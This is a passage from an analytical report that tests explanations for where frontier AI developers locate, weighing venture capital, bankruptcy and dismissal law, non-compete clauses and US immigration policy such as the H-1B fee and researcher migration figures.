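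Defenders of the capital explanation can reply that cross-border investment comes with conditions. American investors often ask a foreign start-up to set up an American parent company, usually in Delaware, because they know the law there and can sell the shares more easily. Y Combinator, a Californian programme that funds very young companies, has long invested only in companies registered in a handful of places, none of them in the EU. Some investors also want founders nearby so that they can advise them and introduce them to customers. Christian Sinding, who chairs the Scaleup Europe Fund's investment committee, said in Digi.no's *EQT-topp skal lede nytt EU-fond* that Europe has to find the capital at home so that its new companies don't move to the United States one by one.

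This reply is strongest for companies that haven't raised much money yet. A founder with five employees can move to San Francisco in a month, and the country loses a developer before anyone has counted it. But an American parent company changes only a developer's legal seat if the research staff stay in Paris. Capital can also draw companies to countries other than the United States, as when Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore within months of taking American venture money.

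On this evidence, risk capital helped the United States take the lead, and it now does more to keep other countries from catching up. But an American developer wouldn't necessarily lose access to $285.9 billion by moving abroad. SoftBank and the Gulf funds already invest far from home and might well follow it. American venture funds would probably be more reluctant, and a hyperscaler that wants a customer for its American data centres would have less reason to invest.

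## Testing bankruptcy and employment law

Most attempts to develop a new technology fail. Bankruptcy law divides the loss between a company's owners and its creditors, and employment law determines how much the company must pay the staff it dismisses. If failure costs too much, managers and investors may avoid risky projects even where capital is plentiful. Bradford lists punitive bankruptcy law among the causes of Europe's lag, while Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, mainly blame the cost of dismissing staff.

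### Debts that follow the founder

Founders usually set up a limited company so they aren't liable for its debts. But a bank that lends to a small company often asks the owner for a personal guarantee, a promise to repay the loan if the company can't. If the company then fails, the founder may go bankrupt too. A discharge cancels the debts that remain after the founder hands over whatever the law lets creditors take. Without a discharge, the founder may have to pay old creditors out of every future salary.

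In *Bankruptcy Law and Entrepreneurship* (2008), Armour and Cumming compared the wait for a discharge in 15 European and North American countries from 1990 to 2005. Americans with business debts could get one immediately. Britain cut its wait from three years to one in 2004. Germany introduced a discharge in 1999 with a seven-year wait, which it cut to six years in 2001. Italy and Spain had none throughout the period. For countries without a discharge, Armour and Cumming counted the wait as the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old.

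They then tested whether self-employment rose when a country eased its law, controlling for economic growth, stock market returns and taxes. It rose slightly. When the wait was ten years shorter, the self-employment rate was about 1% higher. Replacing the Italian rule with the American one would raise the rate by about 3.9%, or 39 more self-employed people for every 1,000 a country already has.

A lenient bankruptcy law can also reduce the number of founders, because banks that expect to lose more money make fewer loans. The rise in self-employment suggests that the reassurance to founders outweighs this effect. But the self-employed include farmers, shopkeepers and plumbers. Greece, Italy and Spain had harsh laws and many self-employed people, partly because so many worked in farming. Armour and Cumming accounted for such differences by comparing each country with its own past, but their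 results are still weak evidence about who founds AI companies.

China is a clear counterexample to any claim that founders need an easy discharge. It has more frontier developers than any country except the United States. Yet *The Rise and Fall of Fear of Abuse in Consumer Bankruptcy* lists it among the countries that had only begun to develop rules on personal insolvency. Shenzhen became the first Chinese city to offer a discharge in 2021.

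### Creditors' power over a failing company

A company that can't pay its debts may still be worth saving. In a court-supervised reorganisation, such as Chapter 11 in the United States, the company keeps operating, usually under the same managers. Its creditors have to stop collecting while it negotiates a plan to repay part of what it owes. Other countries give creditors more power to take control and sell the assets. A quick sale may recover more of their money, but it can end research that would have become profitable later.

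Reorganisation can keep a research team together even when the company has to sell some of its patents. *Innovation as a Bankruptcy Lifeline*, a Smith School of Business paper, reports that companies in bankruptcy sell 18% of their patents on average, and that those that sell tend to keep their inventors.

*Bankruptcy Codes and Innovation* (Acharya and Subramanian, 2008) tested whether stronger creditors' rights reduce innovation. It used changes in national law as natural experiments, comparing countries that changed creditors' rights with countries that did not. It measured innovation by counting the American patents that foreign companies applied for and later received between 1978 and 2002. Companies in countries that strengthened creditors' rights produced 9.7% fewer patents than the comparison group. Other inventors also cited those companies' patents 13.3% less often, which suggests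 that the companies gave up important inventions as well as minor ones. In countries that weakened creditors' rights, patents rose by 10.7%.

The timing and pattern of these changes suggest that the law caused them. The effect appeared two years after the law changed, which makes it less likely that falling innovation prompted the new law. It was also larger in industries that produce many patents.

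### Developers without bank loans

Strong creditors' rights have little effect on a company that has no debt. Acharya and Subramanian found that innovative industries in the G7 countries borrow relatively less where creditors' rights are stronger, and borrowing less reduces the risk that a lender will force a sale. If a frontier developer funded by shareholders fails, the shareholders lose their investment whether the company is in Paris or San Francisco, and the founders have usually not personally guaranteed any bank loans.

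However, shareholders can write a similar guarantee into their contracts. Chinese investors often require a company, and sometimes its founder, to buy back their shares if it misses a target such as a stock market listing. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that investors were pursuing the founders of failed start-ups under these clauses. These founders face a harsher penalty for failure than most European founders do, even though they took out no bank loan.

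Bankruptcy law will also matter more as developers borrow more. Mistral, for example, borrowed for its data centre. *Efficient Bankruptcy Bargaining Power and AI Innovation* found that companies already in moderate financial trouble hired more AI workers and produced more AI patents after a change made bankruptcy more efficient and shifted bargaining power from creditors to debtors. This is some evidence of how bankruptcy law affects AI investment by existing companies, but a new laboratory with no debt is in a different position.

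The EU has narrowed the gap with the United States. A 2019 directive requires member states to let honest entrepreneurs obtain a full discharge of their debts within three years, with some exceptions, and to provide procedures for rescuing viable companies before they become insolvent. *Discharge and Entrepreneurship in the Preventive Restructuring Directive* (Arias Varona, Niemi and Hupli, 2020) examines how the directive treats founders. Member states had until July 2021 to apply it, or July 2022 with an extension. In November 2025 negotiators agreed on the text of a second directive, which covers matters such as tracing a bankrupt company's assets and selling a business quickly as a going concern. National law still determines which creditors are paid first.

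A European founder who failed in 2023 therefore faced a much shorter wait to be released from debt than most founders in Armour and Cumming's study. Fear of lifelong debt may have kept some Europeans from founding technology companies in the 1990s, but it poorly explains why so few founded frontier laboratories after ChatGPT.

### The cost of dismissing staff

Bankruptcy and dismissal costs also affect each other. A company in trouble may try to save itself by cutting staff, and if the law makes this slow or expensive, the company may run out of money first. *Bankruptcy and the difficulty of firing* (Stef, 2017) studied 33 countries from 2007 to 2015 and found more bankruptcies where the law restricted dismissals more.

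The cost of dismissing staff is hard to measure because companies rarely publish it by country. Coatanlem and Coste examined about 250 restructuring plans at listed companies, using annual reports, American stock exchange filings and an EU database of announced job cuts. They excluded plans with fewer than 100 dismissals. For each plan, they divided the reported cost by the number of people dismissed and then by the company's average monthly salary. The German chipmaker Infineon, for example, set aside €140 million to cut 500 jobs in 2024, or €280,000 per person. Its average salary was €67,000 a year, so each dismissal cost about 50 months of pay.

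The total includes severance pay and any early retirement, retraining or new jobs in the region that the company has to fund. The table shows the average cost in nine countries and what their technology and biotechnology companies spend on research.

| | Restructuring cost per employee, in months of salary | Plans used for the average | Tech and biotech research, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 63 | 12 | 0.1% |
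| Italy | 52 | 16 | 0.1% |
| France | 38 | 15 | 0.4% |
| Germany | 31 | 18 | 0.6% |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 13 | 0.6% |
| Sweden | 10 | 16 | 1.2% |
| United States | 7 | 22 | 1.6% |
| Denmark | 3.3 | 10 | 2.9% |
| Switzerland | 2.5 | Very few | 1.8% |

Coatanlem and Coste's average for the Netherlands, based on 17 plans, was the same as for Germany. In the American technology industry, the cost was only three to five months.

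The researchers considered only about 140 of the 250 plans reliable enough to use, which makes these averages less solid. They also had to assume that the people dismissed earned the company's average salary, although older and better-paid employees often leave first. Banks and former telephone monopolies push up the Spanish and Italian figures. Telefónica's 2021 plan cost nine years of salary per person because it paid long-serving employees aged 55 or over to retire early. The Danish average counts several plans as costing nothing because the companies reported no restructuring costs. The Swiss average is based partly on worldwide job cuts at UBS, where only about a third of the affected staff were in Switzerland.

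Even so, such errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between France or Germany and the United States. Vallourec, a French maker of steel tubes, published enough detail to compare the three countries within one company. Its dismissals cost 38 months of salary in France, 25 to 39 in Germany and 2.3 in the United States.

### Research spending and the Danish reform

Countries with lower restructuring costs spend more on technology and biotechnology research. A curve fitted to the countries' averages explains 93% of the variation in research spending. Coatanlem and Coste conclude that cheaper dismissals alone might close Europe's innovation gap, and that market fragmentation and access to capital may matter much less than people think.

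That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which is about ten data points. The research figures assign a company's spending to its home country, wherever it does the work, and Roche and Novartis do much of their research outside Switzerland. The paper also gives the Swiss total as 1.8% of GDP in one place and 3% in another. Medicines account for most of the Danish and Swiss success, and Novo Nordisk dominates in Denmark. Neither country has a frontier AI developer, but France has Mistral, despite costs more than ten times as high.

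A change within one country would be better evidence, and Coatanlem and Coste use Denmark as their example. Danish "flexicurity" combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and retraining. They date it from reforms that began in 1994. Private research spending then grew by 125% in eight years, compared with 60% in the United States and 40% in Germany.

But Danish employers could dismiss staff fairly easily long before 1994. The reforms mainly changed benefits and help for unemployed people, so they are a weak test of what happens when dismissals become cheaper. Finland's private research spending, helped by Nokia's rise, grew as fast as Denmark's without the same reform. Spain's grew by 75%, faster than America's, even though dismissing staff in Spain was expensive.

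The argument has nonetheless influenced European policy. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, included restructuring costs in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Science|Business' *Employment protection laws blamed for Europe's lack of innovation* reports that Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organisation, cited the research at a business summit in November 2025. Coatanlem and Coste thank Lamy as one of the donors who made the research possible.

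### Five projects, four failures

Dismissal costs matter most in industries where projects often fail. Coste (2025), in *Europe, Tech and War*, illustrates this with a large company that starts five technology projects, one of which succeeds. The success is worth €80 million. Each failure loses the €10 million invested, and in Europe the company pays an extra €17.5 million to dismiss the staff.

| Millions of euros | American company | European company |
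|---|---|---|
| One success | +80 | +80 |
| Money invested in four failures | −40 | −40 |
| Extra dismissal costs | 0 | −70 |
| **Total** | **+40** | **−30** |

Coste's slides give the European loss as €28 million, but the inputs add up to €30 million. The five projects make money in America and lose it in Europe, although the technology and customers are identical. With these inputs, an American company breaks even if one project in nine succeeds, while a European company needs slightly more than one in four.

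Coatanlem and Coste give a newer example, in which a software project costs €20 million to develop and is worth €400 million if it succeeds. Closing a failed project costs €19 million in the United States and €85 million in Germany. If one project in five succeeds, an American company gains €224 million across the five, while a German company loses €40 million.

The German loss depends on two assumptions, one of which is that four in five projects fail. Coatanlem and Coste write that German restructuring costs rule out projects with less than an even chance of success, but by their own numbers a German company would break even if about 78% of its projects failed. They take the 80% partly from surveys of companies trying to introduce AI, and they acknowledge that these surveys don't measure the success of new products.

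The other assumption is that each failed project grows as large as a business with €100 million in annual revenue before the company closes it. Many projects fail much earlier, when they employ far fewer people. If the failed projects were half that size, the German company would gain €130 million instead of losing €40 million.

Wages are also a smaller part of the risk in frontier AI than in ordinary software. A developer with 1,000 employees earning $300,000 a year each would pay $950 million to dismiss them all at the French average and $175 million at the American one. The $775 million difference is only about 6% of what OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle per year for each gigawatt of computing capacity. A failed developer may lose far more on chips and cloud contracts than on severance pay.

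### Employment protection and the use of AI

The European Commission has also studied how dismissal rules affect companies that use AI rather than develop it. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026), a Commission paper from April, found that companies use AI less in countries with stricter employment protection. The gap between countries is widest among large companies. Introducing AI often means reassigning tasks and sometimes cutting jobs, so expensive dismissals could make it less profitable.

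The main estimates come from Canton's Dutch article *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), which analyses about 12,100 companies from a 2025 survey. Companies were 9.5 percentage points less likely to use AI for each additional point on an OECD index of how strictly their country regulates collective dismissals. The link with cloud computing was close to zero, as one would expect if the obstacle is the cost of reorganising staff. But the link with digital security was as strong as the link with AI, even though a company can usually install security software without reorganising staff. Some other difference between the countries may therefore explain part of the result.

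Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used a design less exposed to this problem, comparing industries within 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. If dismissal rules slow the use of AI, the effect should be strongest in industries where many workers change jobs each year, and that is what they found. They caution that the theory is ambiguous, because secure jobs can also encourage companies to train their staff.

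Slow adoption at home does limited harm to a developer that can sell its model abroad. The adoption studies are therefore better evidence about Europe's future productivity than about why Europe has so few frontier developers.

### Evidence that job protection helps innovation

Protection from dismissal can also encourage people to take risks. Suppose an engineer spends three years on a difficult invention. If it succeeds, the employer could dismiss the engineer to avoid sharing the profits. An engineer who expects this will make less effort. A law against dismissals in bad faith reduces that fear.

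*Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2014) tested this idea in the United States, where employers can normally dismiss people without giving a reason. State courts introduced exceptions at different times, so states with an exception could be compared with states without one. The study found that innovation and the creation of new companies both increased, with patents rising by 12.2% and citations by 18.8%. The exception for dismissals in bad faith had a significant effect only in industries that innovate a lot. A Californian court recognised this exception in 1980, so Silicon Valley grew up with some of the protection that the study associates with more innovation.

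This result is compatible with a high cost of failure in Europe. An American law that protects a successful inventor from a dishonest employer doesn't require the employer to pay three years of salary when it closes a failed project. Protecting individuals and letting companies close projects cheaply could both help innovation.

Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian's earlier paper, *Labor Laws and Innovation*, is harder to reconcile with Coatanlem and Coste. They found that stricter dismissal laws increased innovation within a country, especially in the most innovative industries. They argue that staff have more freedom to experiment when a company can't easily punish short-term failure. They followed countries through several changes in law, which tests cause and effect better than comparing national averages. However, a patent count can miss companies that never start a risky business.

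TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, rejects the link between job protection and weak AI investment. Its May 2026 paper, *Employment Protection Works*, responds to the OECD's statement that strict employment protection was emerging as a possible key reason for continental Europe's lag in high technology. The paper attributes the lag to fragmented capital markets and a shortage of venture capital, and American success partly to public research funding. It adds that countries with very different job protection often have similarly low AI investment.

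That last point is a persuasive argument that flexible dismissal rules are not enough to attract AI investment. It doesn't show that strict rules are harmless, since a country can lack AI investment for several reasons at once. Dismissal costs may also contribute to the shortage of venture capital that the unions blame. According to an OECD study that TUAC itself cites, productivity rose by 1% a year at companies where Italy's 2015 labour reform removed some job protection rules. TUAC objects that workers received a smaller share of the gains.

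### Large companies and new laboratories

A founder starting an AI laboratory has little reason to fear the averages in the table, because severance pay usually rises with years of service. Coatanlem and Coste give one month of pay per year of service as a common European rule of thumb. Under that rule, a laboratory would owe someone who had worked there for three years about three months of pay, roughly what American technology companies spend. Among the Spanish companies in the study, Vodafone paid 157 months of salary per person, while Holaluz, a much smaller company, paid two.

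Large companies can still affect whether new laboratories appear. Dismissal costs may have discouraged European companies from entering software and internet services decades ago, leaving Europe without a company that could fund a frontier laboratory from its profits, as Google and ByteDance do. But market fragmentation and a lack of venture capital could have had the same effect.

Large companies also buy start-ups, and a buyer will pay less if it expects high dismissal costs. In Coste's example, a start-up is worth $300 million to a buyer in the United States. In Germany, closing it after a failed takeover would cost $120 million, so the buyer deducts half of that and offers $240 million. Coste estimates that lower sale prices reduce the annual return of German venture funds from 15% to 11%. The measured gap in returns between American and European funds was about five percentage points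 from 1998 to 2018, but many other differences could have produced it.

Delay may be a greater problem than cost when the technology changes quickly. Coatanlem and Coste report that large German companies expected their restructuring plans to take 4.3 years on average. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023 and finished them by the end of March. Meta cut about a quarter of its staff in two rounds, then hired roughly 10,000 engineers and greatly increased its spending on AI computing. Coatanlem and Coste write that in France a company can't hire people with similar skills for a year after such cuts.

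They present the American job cuts as a response to ChatGPT, which is only partly convincing because Meta announced its first round on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. European companies can also cut jobs faster than the German average if they pay enough. SAP, for example, expected to cut nearly 3,500 German jobs in about four months, mostly through voluntary early retirement.

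Coatanlem and Coste want to loosen the rules only for high earners, and Coste's slides suggest a threshold of about €50,000 a year. This would cover most AI researchers and leave most workers protected. The change would make it easier for an established European company to start an AI project and stop it if it failed. It would do less for a new laboratory, whose dismissal costs are already low.

High dismissal costs also make leaving a country expensive. If the developer with 1,000 employees moved abroad and dismissed half of them, it would pay $475 million at the French average and $87.5 million at the American one. Strict dismissal rules may therefore deter a company both from opening a large office and from closing it later.

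### Non-compete clauses

Employment law also affects where people can work after they leave a job. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for a set period. California has refused to enforce most of these clauses since 1872. Many other American states enforce them within limits, as do Britain, France, Germany and China.

Ronald Gilson, an American law professor, argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's rule against non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Californian engineers could take their experience to a new employer or start their own company. Massachusetts courts enforced non-competes, so engineers there had more reason to stay where they were. Each company would rather keep its staff, but the region benefits when know-how spreads. However,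 Gilson compared only two regions, and they also differed in business culture and in the kinds of computers they made.

Michigan provides a better test. The state banned non-competes until 1985, when legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a broader antitrust reform. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. After the repeal, inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employer, compared with those in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. The effect was larger for people with narrow technical specialisms, which many researchers who train frontier models have.

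Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015) that enforcing non-competes drives some inventors to states that don't enforce them, and that those who leave tend to have produced more influential work than those who stay.

Anthropic shows how such freedom can help create a frontier developer. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company in early 2021. A one-year non-compete could have delayed them until the end of 2021. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes in Britain and paying some researchers their salary for up to a year while they waited to join a rival. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not pass it into law, and it consulted on reform again in late 2025.

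Still, enforceable non-competes don't always prevent new laboratories from forming. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta and started their company in Paris in 2023. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation, yet China has produced several frontier developers. California's ban on non-competes probably helps an existing cluster of laboratories grow, because each new company can recruit from the others.

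The rule is also more valuable to a founder than to an established developer. OpenAI and Anthropic can hire each other's researchers without a long wait, so each can lose staff as easily as it can recruit them. A Californian developer that moved to London could make its new researchers wait up to a year before joining a competitor, though the best candidates might demand higher pay in return or choose a rival that had stayed in San Francisco.

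## Testing immigration policy

California's ban on non-competes lets laboratories hire from one another, but many of the people they hire grew up in other countries. If those people can't get American visas, they may join a foreign developer or an American developer's office abroad. Weak recruitment of foreign talent is one of Bradford's four explanations for Europe's lag.

### Routes into the United States

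Most young foreign researchers arrive as students, on an F-1 visa. After graduating, they may work for one year under Optional Practical Training, or for three years if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. To stay longer, they usually need an employer to petition for an H-1B, a visa for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree. It normally lasts up to six years.

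Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with an advanced American degree. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from this cap. For other employers, demand exceeds the cap, so the government holds a lottery. Every entry used to have the same chance. Akin Gump's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* (2025) describes a new rule that raises the odds for highly paid hires and lowers them for others, including entry-level staff. The rule took effect on 27 February 2026, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. It gives a person in the highest of four wage bands four entries and a person in the lowest band one. This probably helps frontier developers, which pay high salaries, more than start-ups that pay partly in shares.

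The O-1A visa for "extraordinary ability" has no cap or lottery. Applicants need a major award or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as influential research or high pay. A well-known researcher can often qualify, but a new graduate may not. A company can also hire someone at a foreign office and, after a year, transfer them to the United States on an L-1 visa.

Permanent residence is harder for some nationalities to get. Citizens of any one country can normally receive at most about 7% of the green cards available each year, so Indian and Chinese applicants may wait many years.

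Other countries offer researchers some simpler routes:

| | Main routes | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Global Talent visa, High Potential Individual visa | Neither requires a job offer. The second is for recent graduates of leading foreign universities. |
| Canada | Global Talent Stream, Express Entry | The first aims to process work permits in two weeks. The second grants permanent residence by points. |
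| EU | Blue Card | It requires a job offer and a minimum salary. Each member state issues its own, and Denmark and Ireland do not take part. |
| China | K visa, since October 2025 | It lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. |

In July 2023, Canada offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas, and applications reached the limit within two days. But an easy visa doesn't guarantee that researchers will stay. According to Stanford HAI, Canada gained many AI researchers around 2020 but was losing more than it gained by 2025. Neither Canada's visas nor Britain's have been enough to produce a group of frontier developers like California's.

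### Where researchers and founders come from

Frontier developers don't publish their researchers' countries of origin, so the best evidence comes from conference papers and company announcements. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, studied researchers with papers accepted at the leading AI conference, NeurIPS, in 2022, and counted the country of each researcher's first degree as their country of origin. Of the top-tier researchers working in the United States, 38% had earned that degree in China, up from 27% in 2019, and 37% had earned it in the United States.

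Meta's hiring suggests a similar dependence on immigrants. The New York Times reported that all 11 recruits the company named to its new superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, seven of them from China.

Many founders are immigrants too. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found at least one immigrant founder at 25 (60%) of the 42 American companies on Forbes magazine's 2025 list of leading AI start-ups. OpenAI's founders included Ilya Sutskever, who came from Russia by way of Israel and Canada, and Wojciech Zaremba, from Poland. Anthropic's founders were mostly American, but Jack Clark came from Britain and Chris Olah from Canada.

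Leading Chinese researchers who settled in the United States have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed 100 who worked at American universities or companies in 2019 and found that 87 still did six years later. These people had already built careers in America, so their choices are weak evidence of whether today's students will come or stay. MacroPolo found that the share of top-tier researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022. Both findings can be true if few people returned to China but more began their careers there.

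High immigrant shares don't prove that open immigration caused the American lead. If Zaremba had stayed in Poland, OpenAI might have hired an American for the same work. Natural experiments with visa rules give a better estimate of what immigration adds.

### What happened when the visa cap changed

Congress raised the H-1B cap from 65,000 to 115,000 in fiscal year 1999 and to 195,000 in 2001, then let it fall back to 65,000 in 2004. William Kerr and William Lincoln's *The Supply Side of Innovation* (2010) studied the effects of these changes by comparing cities that relied heavily on H-1B workers with cities that relied on them less. If the visas increased innovation, patents should have grown faster in the more dependent cities when the cap was high. The paper used inventors' names to estimate how many patents came from people of Indian or Chinese origin.

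When the national H-1B population grew by 10%, patenting by inventors with Indian and Chinese names grew by an extra 1% to 4% in cities that were one standard deviation more dependent on the programme. Total patenting in those cities grew by an extra 0.3% to 0.7%. Inventors with English names patented no less than before, so immigrants seem to have added to American invention without displacing other inventors. These results don't rule out the possibility that the dependent cities would have grown faster anyway, since the visa cap was highest around the dot-com boom.

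A lottery avoids this problem because chance decides which companies get their workers. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared companies that won and lost the H-1B visa lottery in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022). They found that an extra H-1B visa had at most a modest effect on a company's patents and largely replaced other hiring. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kerr and Lincoln. A company that loses one visa can often hire someone who is already in the country, whereas a lower national cap leaves fewer such people to hire.

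Start-ups may find it harder to replace a worker. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner (2022) found that start-ups with better luck in the H-1B visa lottery were more likely to attract venture capital and later to go public or be acquired. A new AI laboratory is more like these start-ups than like the average H-1B employer, particularly if it needs one of the few people who know how to run a very large training job.

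### Research jobs that moved abroad

The clearest evidence that a rule can move research work comes from Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* Glennon matched visa records to government surveys of American multinationals' foreign offices. One test compared companies that relied heavily on H-1B visas with other companies, before and after the visa cap fell in 2004. Another used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, in which some companies lost more applicants than others by chance.

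In both tests, companies that were denied visas for workers hired more people abroad. On average they added about 0.4 foreign jobs for each refusal, and the most international companies added about 0.9. The response was strongest among companies that did a lot of research, and the jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China. When Microsoft announced a development centre near Vancouver in 2007, it said the centre would help it keep skilled people affected by American immigration problems.

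The companies in the study relocated only some of their research jobs, without moving their headquarters or becoming foreign companies. This is far less disruptive than moving a whole company.

Glennon's figure of 0.9 can't be used to forecast the effect of a safety rule. A company that is refused a visa for a worker can hire that person in another country, but hiring abroad wouldn't help a developer avoid a duty to test every model it sells in the United States. A safety rule that applied only to research done in the United States would be closer to the visa case, but moving a team that works together on a frontier model is much harder than moving one engineer's job to an existing office in Toronto.

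### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with new H-1B petitions. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) presented the proclamation as a way to curb abuses and protect American workers. *What to know about Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas* (Wiseman, 2026) explains that critics have long accused companies of using the programme to replace Americans.

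The fee mainly affected people whom employers recruited from abroad. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee* records that a month after the announcement, the immigration service exempted people already in the United States if it approved their change to H-1B status. Most foreign graduates of American universities could therefore still move from a student visa to an H-1B without paying the fee.

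Judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. A federal court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but one in Massachusetts struck it down on 8 June 2026 as a tax that Congress had never authorised. On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend the second ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Brown University (2026) advised in August that the government was not enforcing the fee. Trump nonetheless extended the order for another year in September, while the appeals continued (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). A California judge also vacated the policies the government had used to put the fee into practice (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

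The administration is also trying to impose a fee through ordinary rulemaking. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, proposes charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap. This would be a much bigger change for AI companies, because it would cover foreign graduates already in the country. Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm, expects lawsuits and expects the fee to apply to petitions filed in 2027 if the government adopts the rule. Universities and non-profit research institutes would remain exempt.

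A frontier developer could easily afford either fee. Spread over six years, $100,000 is about $16,700 a year, or less than 6% of a $300,000 salary. A developer that hired 100 people this way each year would pay $10 million, a tiny fraction of what it spends on compute. But a start-up with $2 million would spend a quarter of it on fees for five hires.

The new fee could help the richest developers. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026), the Institute for Progress warned that the fee could reduce demand so much that employers no longer fill the 85,000 places. The lottery would then be unnecessary, and a developer willing to pay could hire every qualified candidate it wanted. The country would still lose workers whose employers couldn't pay, including some who might later have founded laboratories.

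Pavithran reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, has taken steps to expand its operations in India as American immigration rules change. Glennon's study predicts this response, but the expansion doesn't show whether any frontier research has moved.

The government has also tried to restrict student visas. A final rule would set firm time limits on them, but a court has blocked it and the government wants it reinstated, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule*.

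### The fall in arrivals

*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. Stanford HAI gives the same percentages in the highlights of the full report. The detailed chapter, however, measures net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. The 12-month rolling average of net flow to the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

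Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals don't. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 870 leave, for a net gain of 130. If 1,000 arrive again the next year but 974 leave, the net gain falls by 80%, to 26. The published figures don't distinguish fewer arrivals from more departures, which would call for different policies.

If the two percentages refer to this net flow, it was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. It would then have risen from 2017 to its 2022 peak, and about two thirds of the drop from that peak would have come before 2025. The $100,000 fee began in late September 2025, so it can explain very little of the decline. Layoffs at technology companies in 2022 and 2023 may have contributed to the decline before 2025.

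The data also leave out many of the people who matter most to frontier AI. Zeki, the company that supplies the data, identifies researchers from public work such as papers, datasets and models. It covers only talent outside China, so it may miss much of the movement between China and the United States. Frontier developers publish less than they used to, so a researcher who joins one may disappear from the public record. Recent moves can also appear late, because a researcher may not publish from a new institution for a year or more.

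No other country in the data has gained what the United States lost. Even after the collapse, the United States had the largest net inflow in 2025, followed by Britain at 5.2 and Saudi Arabia at 3.1. India had a net outflow of 16.9.

### How long the lead could outlast the fall

American developers still led in late 2026, with Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind. This counts against the idea that the lead depends on each year's new arrivals. Immigration could still be important, because the immigrants building today's models mostly arrived years ago.

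Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, which comes second. If the net-flow figures are monthly averages, as their label suggests, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 (1.8% of the current total) and 312 in 2025 (0.14%). A few years of low net inflow would therefore barely change the total.

The loss of researchers would build up slowly. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 researchers leave the country or the field each year, and that foreign recruits used to fill 20 of those places. If foreign recruitment stopped completely and nobody else filled those 20 places each year, 900 researchers would remain after five years. But a developer that wants to double its staff in that time would notice the shortage much sooner.

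The delay also depends on whom the country fails to attract. An experienced engineer can contribute to a model within months, so losing such people could affect American developers within a year or two. A doctorate takes five or six years, so a shortage of new doctoral students in 2025 would mostly affect laboratories after 2030. Ashish Vaswani, for example, came from India in the 2000s and finished a doctorate at the University of Southern California in 2014. In 2017 he was named first on the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and its rivals rely. ChatGPT came out in 2022. The effect on the founding of new companies could take even longer than the effect on research.

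The continued American lead is therefore weak evidence either way until about 2030. Earlier signs would include more unfilled research jobs, faster growth at American developers' foreign offices, and fewer foreign students starting doctorates in AI.

### China's home-trained researchers

China has reached second place in frontier AI with little immigration. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, traced the careers of researchers named on DeepSeek's papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). More than half of the 201 whose careers they could trace had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of them had since returned to China.

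The Chinese government has also reportedly tried to keep such people from leaving. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. Outsiders can't tell how many people these limits cover. The limits may prevent some departures, but they could also discourage Chinese researchers already abroad from returning.

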